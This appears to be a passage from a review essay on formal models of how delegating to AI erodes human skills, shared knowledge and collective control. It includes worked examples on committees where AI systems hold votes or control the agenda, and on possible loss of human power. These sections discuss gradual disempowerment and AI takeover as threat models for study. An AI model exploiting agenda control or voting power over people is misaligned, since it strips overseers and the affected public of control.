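X is the stock of general knowledge, e is effort, and q is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The 0.5 is what people know about their own circumstances without trying. P converts an amount of knowledge into the chance that a judgement is close enough to the truth. Because the two chances multiply, understanding your own needs is worthless if you know nothing about suppliers. Effort also adds to the next generation's X, but each person's contribution is too small to influence how hard they try. Old knowledge also loses value as the world changes.

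The table shows where this version of the model settles, using invented numbers. Knowledge is measured as precision, one divided by the variance of the error. Ten people pool what they learn, effort e lowers a person's payoff by e²/2, and change in the world adds 0.1 to the variance of the shared estimate each period.

| AI accuracy, q | Effort | General part right | Own circumstances right | Payoff |
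| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.29 | 96% | 63% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 92% | 80% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 86% | 89% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 71% | 97% | 0.68 |
| 8 | Under 0.001 | 40% | Over 99% | 0.40 |

The payoff peaks when the AI's accuracy is about 2. Beyond that, better advice adds little because people already judge their own circumstances well, while the shrinking stock of general knowledge hurts them more and more. At an accuracy of 8, they are worse off than without AI. No one can avoid this by acting alone, because for any given stock of general knowledge, each person does better with the more accurate AI.

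General knowledge declines smoothly in this example, but it can also collapse if effort responds strongly enough to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the dividing line is an elasticity of 4, meaning a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 4%. Suppose little general knowledge is left and three-quarters of it disappears. The reward for effort halves, and the effort needed to maintain the remaining stock falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 4, actual effort also falls to a sixteenth, which is just enough to maintain the stock. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a thirty-second and the stock keeps shrinking.

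A new calculation shows how fragile the system then becomes. Suppose the elasticity is 5 and a hundred people pool their knowledge, with everything else as before. Without AI, the stock of general knowledge settles at 2.5, which is enough to get the general part right 89% of the time, and it collapses only if it starts below a tipping point of 0.04. An AI with an accuracy of 0.1 lowers the settled level to 1.2 and raises the tipping point to 0.22. With an accuracy of 0.15, general knowledge disappears wherever it starts. Yet this AI is barely useful, since someone who made no effort would judge their own circumstances correctly 58% of the time with it and 52% without it.

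An elasticity above 4 seems high, since a 10% cut in the reward would have to reduce effort by more than a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured the elasticity. It probably differs between fields. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that required years of training make doctors' effort less elastic. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI can still reduce knowledge and welfare, as in the table, but there is no tipping point.

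Each person in this model lives for only one period, so no individual has a habit, but society as a whole behaves as if it had one. When one generation makes less effort, the next inherits less general knowledge, gains less from trying, and so makes less effort too.

The main version of the model assumes that AI produces no general knowledge. This is already false in areas such as formal proof and algorithm design, where software can check the answers. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add to general knowledge, it no longer falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it. The worry is therefore more convincing for subjects like supplier reliability, where checking an answer can take years.

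Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap. Real societies include knowledgeable older people who can teach the young, and Robbins argues that adding them to the model would change its stability results. They could at least slow a collapse. Whether they could prevent one presumably depends on whether the young still want to learn from them.

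The evidence so far concerns what people contribute. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less on topics that ChatGPT covers well. Neither finding shows that people collectively know less. Many of the missing questions may already have had public answers.

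### Worse work for other people

Delegation can also harm whoever has to use the result. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models people working in pairs on a task such as a joint report. Each person can work unaided, use AI or do nothing, and over time people copy whoever is doing better.

In one case, two people who work unaided each get a benefit of 4.5, half from their own work and half from their partner's. Working unaided subtracts 2 from the worker's payoff, and using AI subtracts 1.5. AI work is as good as unaided work at first, but it gets worse as more people use AI, because new models learn from the output of older ones. With the strength of this collapse set to 2, AI work is worth 2.25 to each partner when hardly anyone uses it and 1.25 when everyone does.

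| Share using AI | Payoff from working unaided | Payoff from using AI | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 1.94 | 1.69 | 1.75 |

The average payoff is highest when an eighth of people use AI, but using AI then still gives a person a higher payoff than working unaided, so more people switch. They stop switching when half use AI, because an AI user then saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 from making a worse contribution. Their partner also loses 0.5 from that worse contribution and saves no effort in return. Since half the population uses AI, the average payoff is 0.25 lower than it would be without AI.

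Baumann and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If people would do a task without AI, and AI leads to a stable mix of AI and unaided work, everyone ends up worse off than if AI had never arrived. But if the collapse strength were 0.4 instead of 2, everyone would use AI and the average payoff would rise to 2.6. AI also helps with tasks nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings.

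The assumption that models get worse as more people use them is doubtful. Experiments have shown that models can degrade when they train on their own output, and AI-written text is now common on Wikipedia and in newspapers and scientific papers. Yet new models have kept improving. Baumann and colleagues reply that early damage may be hard to notice. But developers can filter their data and keep an old model if its replacement is worse. An old model could still become outdated, which matters more for journalism than for arithmetic.

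If AI doesn't degrade and its work is as good as people's, the model never produces a loss. But a new calculation with the same costs shows that a similar loss can arise without degradation. Suppose AI work is always worth 0.375 less to each partner than unaided work. A person who uses AI saves 0.5 and loses 0.375, so everyone switches to AI. Each person then loses another 0.375 because their partner also uses AI, and the average payoff again falls to 2.25. The loss disappears once the shortfall is below 0.25, so this problem becomes less serious as AI improves.

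### How habit spreads the harm

Baumann and colleagues show how habit could keep people from using AI only where it helps. They consider two kinds of task, which they call "busy-work" and "poetry". AI raises welfare in busy-work, which people wouldn't do without AI, and lowers it in poetry, which they would. A person with a strong habit has to work the same way on both. The table applies their formulas to people who split their time equally between the two.

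| | Share using AI for poetry | Average payoff with AI | Average payoff without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No habit | 40% | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Strong habit | 93% | 0.95 | 1.60 |

AI is so attractive for busy-work that nearly everyone with a strong habit uses it for poetry too. Habit changes AI's effect on the average payoff from a gain of 0.34 to a loss of 0.65. Much of that change comes from habit being useful when there is no AI, because people who work hard on poetry also do the busy-work. When AI is available, habit lowers the average payoff by 0.39.

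Their habit is also simpler than Becker and Murphy's because it is a cost of switching methods between tasks and doesn't build up with past use. Even a small switching cost makes AI harmful for people who do mostly poetry, and at a cost of 0.2, the outcome is almost the same as with a strong habit. Nobody has tested whether habit spreads AI use between tasks in this way. OpenAI's finding that people try more kinds of task over time fits the idea, but habit isn't the only explanation.

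### When everyone makes the same mistake

People who rely on the same assistant can make worse decisions as a group even when each of them makes better ones. Suppose three buyers vote on which of two suppliers is better, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, because at least two of them have to be wrong at once. If all three follow one assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, each buyer's error rate halves, but the majority's rises to 5%.

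A buyer who follows the assistant improves their own judgement but removes an independent check on everyone else's, which is an externality. An assistant with an error rate below 2.8% would improve the group's decisions too, but its rare mistakes would affect everyone at once, and fewer people would be able to notice them.

Several other models suggest that similar systems can cause collective problems. Baumann and colleagues cite a model in which firms with the same accurate hiring algorithm all pursue the same candidates and end up worse off. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, by Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025),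 models an electrical grid and finds that AI could make the grid less efficient if enough participants used AI and nothing ruled out clearly wasteful decisions.

### Who gets to decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models power directly using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would end this power.

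In a purchasing committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows how this changes when AI systems join or when people leave.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 people | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 10 | 1 | 0 |
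| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose power. Fewer people may take part, as in the second row, or AI systems may gain votes, as in the third and fourth. AI may also control the agenda by choosing which options people see. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the number and spread of decisive coalitions, the size of the smallest ones, and who belongs to them.

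Agenda control is the hardest to detect. If an AI cuts twenty suppliers to two and five people then vote, counting the votes gives the same result as the first row. An auditor would have to check whether any group of members could still choose an excluded supplier. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux points out that people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out.

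The main mathematical result is that the process has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be an AI, a human dictator, or all the members of a committee that requires unanimity, even though each member can block a decision. An auditor therefore has to check who belongs to the coalition as well as how many minimal coalitions there are.

Gafni (2025) offers some support for treating the dictatorial version as a trap. In Gafni's model, groups use their voting rule to decide whether to replace that rule. Under one set of assumptions, a dictatorship is the only rule that no alternative can defeat.

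### From lower welfare to lost control

Most of these models don't include power. In Acemoglu and colleagues' worst case, people know almost nothing, but nobody rules over them. In Baumann and colleagues' model, workers are worse off but still decide for themselves how to work. Moon and Boudreaux's framework includes power but doesn't explain why people would give it up. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that AI erodes people's thinking and democratic accountability together, but it doesn't model how one leads to the other.

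A simple new calculation connects delegation to power. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Some follow an assistant that gives them all the same answer, and the rest are equally likely to vote either way. The assistant's side wins about 85% of the time with 10 followers and about 99% of the time with 20. So an assistant could decide close votes long before most people had a habit of following it, without any change to the voting rules. Its influence would be much smaller if the other voters leaned strongly one way.

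For people to lose control, the assistant must also recommend something that its followers wouldn't have chosen for themselves. If it votes as each user would have voted, the outcome is the same as without it. Perrier uses the term "delegation divergence" for the gap between an AI delegate's aims and the welfare of the person it acts for. When that gap is zero, people who delegate hand over work but no real influence. Loss of control therefore depends on how faithful the assistants are as well as on how much people use them.

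### Delegation without a habit

Competition could lead firms to delegate even if nobody had a habit. Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 while their staff check every order. If one lets AI place orders unchecked, it can cut its prices and earn 12, while the other's profit falls to 6. If both do so, each earns 8. Each firm earns more by delegating, whatever its rival does, but both would prefer that neither delegated.

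Customers gain from the lower prices, so the firms' lost profit doesn't show that society is worse off. The concern is that an owner who wants to keep people in charge may be unable to afford to. This concern is close to the original disempowerment thesis, and it doesn't require an impatient manager like the one in Caosun and Aral's model.

States face similar pressure with more at stake. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that military rivalry could lead states to rush to adopt autonomous weapons without proper safeguards. *AI as Strategist* describes a few experiments with AI models, which suggest, though only anecdotally, that rival AI agents could make dozens of strategic moves a day, too fast for human leaders to control. If so, a general who couldn't keep up would have to delegate to AI, whether or not delegating had become a habit.

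Organisations may start delegating to AI because of competition and continue out of habit. These two causes would lead to different behaviour if the competitive pressure ended. Suppose both firms agree to have staff check orders again. If competition was the only cause, they will return to the old arrangement at once. If their staff have formed a habit or lost the necessary skill, some will keep relying on AI.

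### Could assistants give people more influence?

Many people have little influence to lose because they lack time or expertise. Someone who would never have written a public comment about a threatened forest gains influence if an assistant writes one that accurately states their view. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux describes feeling more capable because AI made it possible to build apps and simulations. But Boudreaux also tries to set out ideas before asking a model, for fear of accepting whatever it suggests.

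AI could also help groups agree. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), a mediator proposes compromises, and in the simplest version people vote for a proposal if it is closer to what they want than the present situation. Suppose a street is never closed to cars, and five neighbours want it closed for 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9 hours a week. They might never agree on anything by themselves, but a mediator who proposes 3 hours would win all five votes.

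But the mediator also controls the agenda. In this example, a majority prefers any proposal above 0 and below 8 hours to the present situation. A mediator that favours long closures could propose 7 hours and win by three votes to two. If a neighbour can then propose 4 hours, that proposal beats 7, also by three votes to two. Whether the mediator helps people reach agreement or steers them therefore depends partly on whether they can add their own options.

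*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) studies how people might strategically choose what to tell AI systems that represent them in group decisions. A neighbour who wants 4 hours might claim to want 9. Loyal assistants would pass on such exaggerations, and the neighbours would still need a fair way to settle their differences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes using established voting methods to give people collective control over how AI itself is developed. If this worked, people could influence the assistants' goals as well as their recommendations.

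The case for aligned assistants is strong when people lose influence because they are busy, badly informed or unable to agree, but it is weaker when others also have assistants. If a logging company can file a thousand polished comments for every one from a resident, the resident may have less influence than before. Even a loyal assistant that negotiates well cannot make an employer or a government need its user's work. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience could become less effective if AI can replace the people who take part.

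## Could the loss be reversed?

In all three main models of skill loss, people who stopped using AI altogether would regain their skills. It is much less certain that anyone would choose to stop, or that regaining skills would restore people's influence.

The word "irreversible" can cover different situations. A buyer who needs two years of practice to judge quotes well again faces a slow recovery. Another buyer could relearn the skill but keeps using the assistant because relearning would mean earning less in the meantime. The loss is truly irreversible only if the buyer could not recover even by trying, perhaps because nobody can teach the job any more or because someone prevents the buyer from relearning it.

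### If everyone stopped delegating

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker only has to return to unaided practice to recover lost skill. At k = 0.3, half of the lost skill returns in about 2.3 years and nine-tenths in about 7.7 years.

With no delegation, Huang and Vishnoi's skill equation becomes

ds/dt = s(1 − s)²

This is positive for any skill between 0 and 1, so people recover from any level above zero. A person who starts at 0.01 gets back to 0.5 in 5.6 of the model's time units. Starting at 0.001 adds only another 2.3.

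Park and colleagues are far more pessimistic. They call full dependence nearly irreversible and estimate that recovery takes about 1/(αε) steps, where α is the learning rate and ε = 0.01 is the small term that lets someone with no skill start learning. At their learning rate of α = 0.05, they say it takes 2,000 steps to go from no skill to a skill level of 0.5.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With delegation at zero, it becomes

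ds/dt = α(s + 0.01)(1 − s)

Solving this equation (a new calculation) gives a time of ln(102)/(1.01α), or about 4.6/α, for skill to rise from zero to 0.5. At α = 0.05, that is 92 steps. The figure of 2,000 is the time someone would need to reach full skill if they always learned as slowly as at the start. But in the equation, people learn faster as they improve, and learn about 25 times as fast at a skill of 0.5 as at zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8, which matches the equation for someone who starts at 0.01.

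They also write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. With the simulation's rates, people who start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate everything for ten years would need about 8 years to get back to 0.8 if each step is a month, and about 20 if each step is a year. No choice of step length gives more than about 30 years.

The next table, also a new calculation, compares how long people take to lose a skill and to regain it.

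| Model | Fall from 0.5 to 0.01, delegating everything | Return to 0.5, delegating nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caosun and Aral | 13 years | 2.3 years |
| Huang and Vishnoi | 51 time units | 5.6 time units |
| Park and colleagues | 130 steps | 78 steps |

Relearning is faster than forgetting in every row, but this follows from the equations and is not a finding about people. All three models also assume that a person who wants to practise has the time, the tasks and someone to learn from.

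### How fast do people relearn?

The AI studies described earlier did not measure this, but research on memory is mildly encouraging. Hermann Ebbinghaus found in the 1880s that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he seemed to have forgotten them. A century later, Harry Bahrick found that people still remembered much of their school Spanish after decades without using it. Park and colleagues cite both in suggesting that ε could be as high as 0.25 for individuals, which would cut their recovery time from 77.8 to 28. But remembering vocabulary is different from judging whether a supplier is reliable.

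People may also relearn slowly while still using AI. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers learn partly from watching the AI succeed and partly from taking over when it fails, so they need some of both. In one period, a worker can close a share of the gap with the AI that is proportional to the AI's chance of working times its chance of failing. If the AI works 95% of the time, that share is only about a fifth of what it would be if the AI worked half the time.

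Organisations have sometimes brought back a skill that a machine had replaced. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s, when ships relied on GPS, and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. This was a fairly easy case because the method was in textbooks, some sailors still used it, and the Navy could order its cadets to take the course.

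### Why people who could go back might not

People who have recovered some skill can easily start losing it again if AI is still available. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, suppose a person whose skill has fallen to 0.01 completely stops using an AI with a skill of 0.5. They match the AI after 5.6 time units, but by the tipping shares given earlier, delegating more than a third of their work would then restart the decline. Matching an AI with a skill of 0.8 takes 10 time units (also a new calculation), and delegating more than 11% of their work would then restart the decline.

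*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) examines whether a whole population would go back to working without AI. In the model, each person either works alone or uses AI. Working alone is worth as much as the person's skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, while using AI is worth the same amount to everyone. People tend to copy others who are doing better.

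Suppose AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 and everyone has come to depend on it. They would all be better off as experts, who earn 1. But the first person to give up AI starts with almost no skill and earns less than 0.6 until they have relearned enough. Few people copy them in the meantime, and those who do also start with almost no skill. Quitting spreads only if each person who quits persuades, on average, more than one other to quit before going back to AI. Lambiotte proves that this happens only if quitters' average skill, over the time they hold out, is higher than the value of AI-assisted work.

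With the paper's standard settings, a population of experts adopts AI only if it is worth more than 1, but a dependent population gives it up only if its value falls below 0.32. In between, people stay with what they are already doing. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the lower threshold to 0.49, while the speed of forgetting has no effect on it. Random experimenting also helps, raising the lower threshold from 0.32 to 0.48 if 2% of decisions are random.

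A temporary advantage can therefore have permanent effects. Lambiotte starts with a mostly skilled population and temporarily raises the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. If people reconsider their choice about once a week and skills adjust over about five weeks, a 15-week boost leaves lasting dependence in none of the simulations, while a 17-week boost leaves it in all of them. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* likewise finds that a population tipped into heavy AI use may stay there even after the cause is reversed.

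People would find it much harder to give up AI if their skills took years to rebuild. At Caosun and Aral's rate of k = 0.3, people who reconsider every week would give up AI only if it were worth less than about 0.01, because they would nearly always go back to it before they had learned anything. If they reconsidered once a year, the threshold would be about 0.4.

Reversal also depends on who still has the skill. Lambiotte compares populations in which 70% of people use AI and average skill is 0.6. Some of these populations return to working alone, while others become fully dependent. In this comparison, a unit of skill held by someone who works without AI contributes about three times as much to a return as a unit held by an AI user, whose skill is fading. A survey that measured only the share of people using AI and their average skill could not distinguish these populations.

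Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data. The people in it copy others without working out what they would earn after switching, and people who plan ahead would sometimes behave differently. A person with no skill who gives up AI for good can expect output worth k/[r(r + k)] today, where r is their discount rate, while staying with an AI worth b gives them b/r. Going back is better if b is below k/(r + k). With k = 0.3, that threshold is 0.75 for a worker with r = 0.1 and 0.48 for a manager with r = 0.33. At b = 0.6, the patient worker would go back and the manager would not.

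Once AI does better work than an expert, patience no longer helps reverse the loss. People who care only about output then have no reason to stop delegating, though others may still want to for the sake of control.

### When there is nobody to learn from

The loss of skills through disuse should be the easiest to reverse. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that the remedy is straightforward in principle, because a school or hospital can bring back the practice that AI displaced. The decline is also easier to notice, since earlier assessments show what the person could do.

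Someone who never learned the skill needs a teacher. Suppose a profession of 1,000 people has only ten skilled members left, and each can train five others over four years. If their trainees also teach, there will be 60 skilled members after four years, 360 after eight and over 2,000 after twelve. If no skilled members were left, the profession would have to relearn the skill from written records and trial and error. Losing the last few experts would therefore make the loss much harder to reverse than a fall from many experts to a few.

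Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that firms are already shrinking the supply of future experts by hiring fewer juniors, because AI now does the routine work that used to train them. The firms may not notice for years. Catrinescu, who applies Caosun and Aral's reasoning to whole cohorts of workers, finds that wage savings rise whether or not a firm is still training replacements. A firm could calculate how long rebuilding its skills would take, but only if it tested its staff without AI.

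Even keeping every entry-level job may not be enough. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people cannot fully write down. Novices learn it by working next to an expert, and in the model they become exactly as skilled as that expert.

Suppose there are twelve novices, and the four best experts have skills of 10, 8, 6 and 4. Each expert needs four novices for the routine work, so the best three experts hire all twelve and pass on an average skill of 8. Then a machine takes over some of that work, and each expert needs only three novices. The fourth expert can now hire the three novices the others no longer need. All twelve still have jobs, and output can rise because four experts are producing instead of three, but the average skill the experts pass on falls to 7.

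The novices who lose their places with the best experts would pay to keep them. But they cannot borrow against their future earnings, so they can offer only their work, which the machine has made less valuable. Ide shows that automation of this kind can slow growth and leave current and future generations worse off overall. It can also do the opposite if it lets the best experts run bigger operations and train more people. In the baseline model, the loss is lasting, but skill still grows from one generation to the next, only more slowly.

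Children may lose more than adults because later learning builds on earlier learning. *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood* (Wei and Zhou, 2026) models a child who builds up knowledge, discipline and judgement, and who can use AI either to help with the thinking or to avoid it. A child who avoids it loses some discipline now and finds later subjects harder. Suppose each unit of knowledge helps a child learn another 0.1 units in every later year. A child who misses one unit at age 6 is 3.1 units behind at 18, while one who misses it at 16 is only 1.2 behind. Wei and Zhou also assume that younger children's abilities are easier to shape, which is another reason early delegation does more harm in their model.

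Wei and Zhou's result doesn't rule out these children catching up as adults, because it is theoretical and concerns the size of the loss. In their model, AI is purely beneficial when children use it to support their own thinking, so AI might replace some of the missing teachers. But that would be little help if people were trying to relearn a skill because AI had become unavailable or they no longer trusted it.

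### When skill is not enough

People can regain a skill without regaining control over decisions that require it. In the purchasing committee described earlier, AI systems hold three of the five votes, so they could outvote the two human members however well those members learned to judge suppliers. To regain control, the humans would have to change the voting rules, and the AI systems or the managers who installed them might be able to block that change.

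Institutions can also disappear through neglect. If a city closes its planning department because an AI handles applications, anyone who later wants humans to make those decisions again has to find staff, money and legal authority. Companies that profit from the AI system would have reason to lobby against the change. Reversal would still be possible, but its supporters would need some way to put pressure on its opponents.

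People have regained power many times. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after the death of Francisco Franco, its dictator for 36 years. But the Spanish state still depended on its people, who could go on strike. If AI removed that dependence, as the gradual disempowerment thesis predicts, such cases would be much weaker evidence about the chances of recovery. The possible end of that dependence is the strongest reason to think that a loss of control could be permanent, and it applies whether or not people form a habit of delegating to AI.

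### Why keep an ability you don't use?

An ability that people never use can still be worth paying for if they might need it later and could not get it back quickly. Economists call this option value.

Suppose a firm's buyers can do work worth 10 without AI, and an AI assistant's work will certainly be worth 12 next year. The buyers' skill then adds nothing to the firm's output. Now suppose the assistant's work is equally likely to be worth 4 or 20, because the provider might raise its price or start favouring suppliers that pay the provider. The average is still 12, but a firm with skilled buyers can switch back in the bad case and get 10 instead of 4. It gains 6 half the time, so it should be willing to pay up to 3 to keep its buyers in practice.

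The amount depends on how easily the firm could recover. If its buyers could relearn fast enough to produce 8 in the bad year, keeping them in practice would be worth only 1. Option value therefore justifies spending more on skills that take years to rebuild, or that only a few people still have, than on skills anyone could relearn in a month.

A firm that plans only for the most likely future will probably keep too little of its buyers' skill. If there is a 10% chance each year that it will need that skill, letting it go looks sensible in any single year, but the chance of needing it at least once in ten years is about 65%. The firm may also assume that it could hire skilled buyers from a rival, which won't work if its rivals have made the same assumption.

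Option value does not justify preserving every skill, because practice takes time that people could spend on something else, and many old skills will never be useful again. A backup skill is also worth much less if nobody notices that the assistant has got worse.

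## Which interventions do the models favour?

Caosun and Aral show that having AI never makes a person worse off if they understand what delegation will do to their skill and bear all the consequences themselves. A tax or a ban could only push such a person away from a plan that suits them. An intervention is therefore justified only if it corrects a specific fault, such as harm to other people, weak self-control, ignorance of the skill loss, or a decision-maker who doesn't bear that loss.

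Ignorance is probably the easiest of these problems to address. The loss of skill won't show in output figures early on, because AI raises output at first whenever people choose to adopt it. Caosun and Aral therefore recommend regular tests without AI, and asking workers to explain their reasoning as well as deliver results. A yearly test would take a buyer an afternoon. But it wouldn't change the mind of someone who already knew the result. Participants in the social media experiment, for example, foresaw their habit and mostly ignored it.

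### Taxing harm to other people

Suppose other people value each unit of a buyer's skill at z a year, perhaps because the buyer trains juniors or notices when an assistant's ranking is wrong. The effect of losing one unit shrinks at rate k, and other people discount the future at rate r, so the loss costs them z/(r + k) in total. Delegating everything destroys k·S̄ units of skill a year. A tax that makes the buyer take this harm into account is therefore

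charge per unit of delegation = z·k·S̄/(r + k)

The formula is new, but it follows from Caosun and Aral's result that workers use less AI when their skill has value outside the job. With z = 0.2 and the earlier buyer's numbers (A = b = g = S̄ = 1, k = 0.3 and r = 0.1), the charge is 0.15. The buyer now delegates until the gain from delegating slightly more, 1 − 2a, falls to 0.90 instead of 0.75.

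| | Share delegated | Long-run skill | Buyer's total | Other people's total | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0% | 1.000 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| AI without a tax | 12.5% | 0.875 | 10.16 | 1.81 | 11.97 |
| AI with a tax of 0.15 | 5% | 0.950 | 10.10 | 1.93 | 12.03 |

The totals leave out the tax payments, which only move money from the buyer to the government. In this example, untaxed AI is slightly worse for society than no AI, and taxed AI is better than either. But the tax raises the total by only about half of one percent, and collecting it could easily cost that much.

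The right charge on delegation does not depend on b, which measures how much the AI's usefulness depends on the user's skill. Skill fades at the same rate whatever b is, so each unit of delegation does the same harm to others. A government would still need to know z and k, which nobody has measured, and to observe delegation. It could tax messages or subscriptions, but a fee per message would charge a buyer who asks the assistant for each supplier's delivery record as much as one who lets it choose the supplier.

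Paying people 0.15 for each unit of unaided work would change their choices in the same way as the tax. The payment may be easier when the useful part of the work is visible, such as training a junior or answering a question in public. If many buyers make the same mistake because they follow the same assistant, they could fix that by using different assistants without delegating any less, so neither the tax nor the payment is a good answer to that problem.

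### Would it help to make advice worse?

In the model of shared knowledge, people are best off when AI advice is only moderately accurate, which suggests that a government should limit its accuracy. In the earlier example, capping accuracy at 2 when it would otherwise be 4 would raise the average payoff from 0.68 to 0.76.

Subsidising effort works better because people get the good advice and still contribute to what everyone knows. Suppose the advice stays at an accuracy of 4, and a subsidy raises effort to the level people chose when accuracy was 1. They would then get the general part right 92% of the time and their own circumstances right 97% of the time, for a payoff of about 0.88 after the cost of effort (a new calculation).

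A cap would also be hard to defend to a patient who gets a worse answer about their own illness. Any one person does better with more accurate advice, so the patient would have good reason to look for a provider in a country without the cap. A cap makes sense only if a government can control the accuracy of advice but cannot tell who is contributing knowledge, and the reverse seems more likely.

### Self-control: taxes or limits?

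People with present bias count only a fraction, w, of the future cost of delegating. A tax of (1 − w)·k·S̄/(r + k) can make up for the part they ignore. For the earlier buyer with w = 0.7, the tax is 0.225 and lowers delegation from 24% to the 12.5% the buyer would have planned in advance.

The trouble is that everyone pays the same tax. A buyer without present bias would cut delegation from 12.5% to about 1%, and would lose exactly as much as the first buyer gained. If half of all buyers have w = 0.7 and half have no bias, the best single tax is half as large. It removes only half of the average loss. (These are new calculations, and they again leave out the tax payments.)

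Limits that people set for themselves avoid this problem, because people who don't need a limit don't have to set one. A buyer who foresees their own weakness could cap delegation at 12.5% and get the full benefit. A naive buyer wouldn't set a cap, because they expect to behave better tomorrow.

When Allcott and colleagues gave people a limit-setting tool, 89% chose to use it, and it lowered social media use by 16% on average. Few people use the similar tools already on phones, partly because they are buried in settings menus. Participants in the study also had guidance in choosing their limits, so a government that merely required the tools to exist should expect a smaller effect. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a government could require regular prompts, or default limits that users can change or turn off.

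A limit also has to be hard enough to break. Most built-in tools let people override a limit immediately, but people may abandon a tool after the first emergency if they can't override its limits at all. In the experiment, some participants could extend a limit immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it. A short wait could be enough if the temptation passes quickly. Allcott and colleagues are still studying which delay works best.

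Time limits are a poor fit for AI because someone who delegates a report spends less time on it. A better limit would apply to the task. For example, a buyer could tell the assistant to withhold its ranking of suppliers until the buyer has entered their own. The buyer would still get the advice and would also see how often the two rankings differ.

Governments can also impose limits, and China has started to do so for AI companions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the country's draft rules of December 2025 required apps to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to ask them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final measures came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Duball explains in *China's regulation on AI companions takes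 force* that the measures make providers liable if they don't comply.

According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, only China's rules directly address deskilling and AI addiction. But the provisions they describe concern mental health and time spent using AI, and would do little for a buyer's ability to judge a quote. The draft rules covered AI that communicates like a person and engages users emotionally, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted could mean only companion apps or nearly every chatbot. It is too early to tell whether the rules work.

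Users can also sue. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues warn that courts will struggle to distinguish features that weaken self-control from those that people simply enjoy. Their test is whether users would reject the feature if they chose in advance. People might differ on whether they would reject a button that offers to draft every reply.

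### Temporary prices and free trials

A permanent price rise reduces delegation more than a temporary one because lower use in one week adds to the price's effect in the next. The buyer in the earlier example, who delegates 14 tasks a week plus 0.3 for every task delegated the week before, settles at 20. If a higher price cuts the base of 14 to 12.6 and stays in place, the buyer settles at 18, two fewer tasks every week. If the higher price lasts only one week, the buyer delegates two fewer tasks in total, most of them in that week.

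The effect of the payments in the social media experiment had mostly faded six weeks after they ended. The effect of a temporary tax on AI, or of a single "AI-free month", would probably fade too, unless it took people across a tipping point.

Companies can use a tipping point in the other direction by offering free access at first. Suppose an assistant's work is worth 1.05 a year, a fully skilled buyer's own work is worth 1, and the buyer must delegate everything or nothing. As before, k = 0.3 and r = 0.1. If the assistant costs 0.15, it is worth 0.90 after the fee, so a skilled buyer turns it down. If it is free and the buyer expects it to stay free, they accept it.

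After two years, the buyer's skill has fallen to 0.55 and the provider introduces the fee of 0.15. Going back to unaided work is now worth 8.87 in total, because the buyer has to relearn, while continuing to delegate is worth 9.00. So the buyer pays a fee they would have refused at the start. Once their skill is gone, the provider can charge up to 0.30, six times the most a skilled buyer would pay.

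The free trial traps only people who don't see the fee coming. A buyer who knew the fee would start in two years could expect a total of 9.27 from accepting the trial and 10 from refusing it. The simplest remedy is to make providers commit to their later prices before people sign up. An impatient buyer or a manager who expects to leave might still accept.

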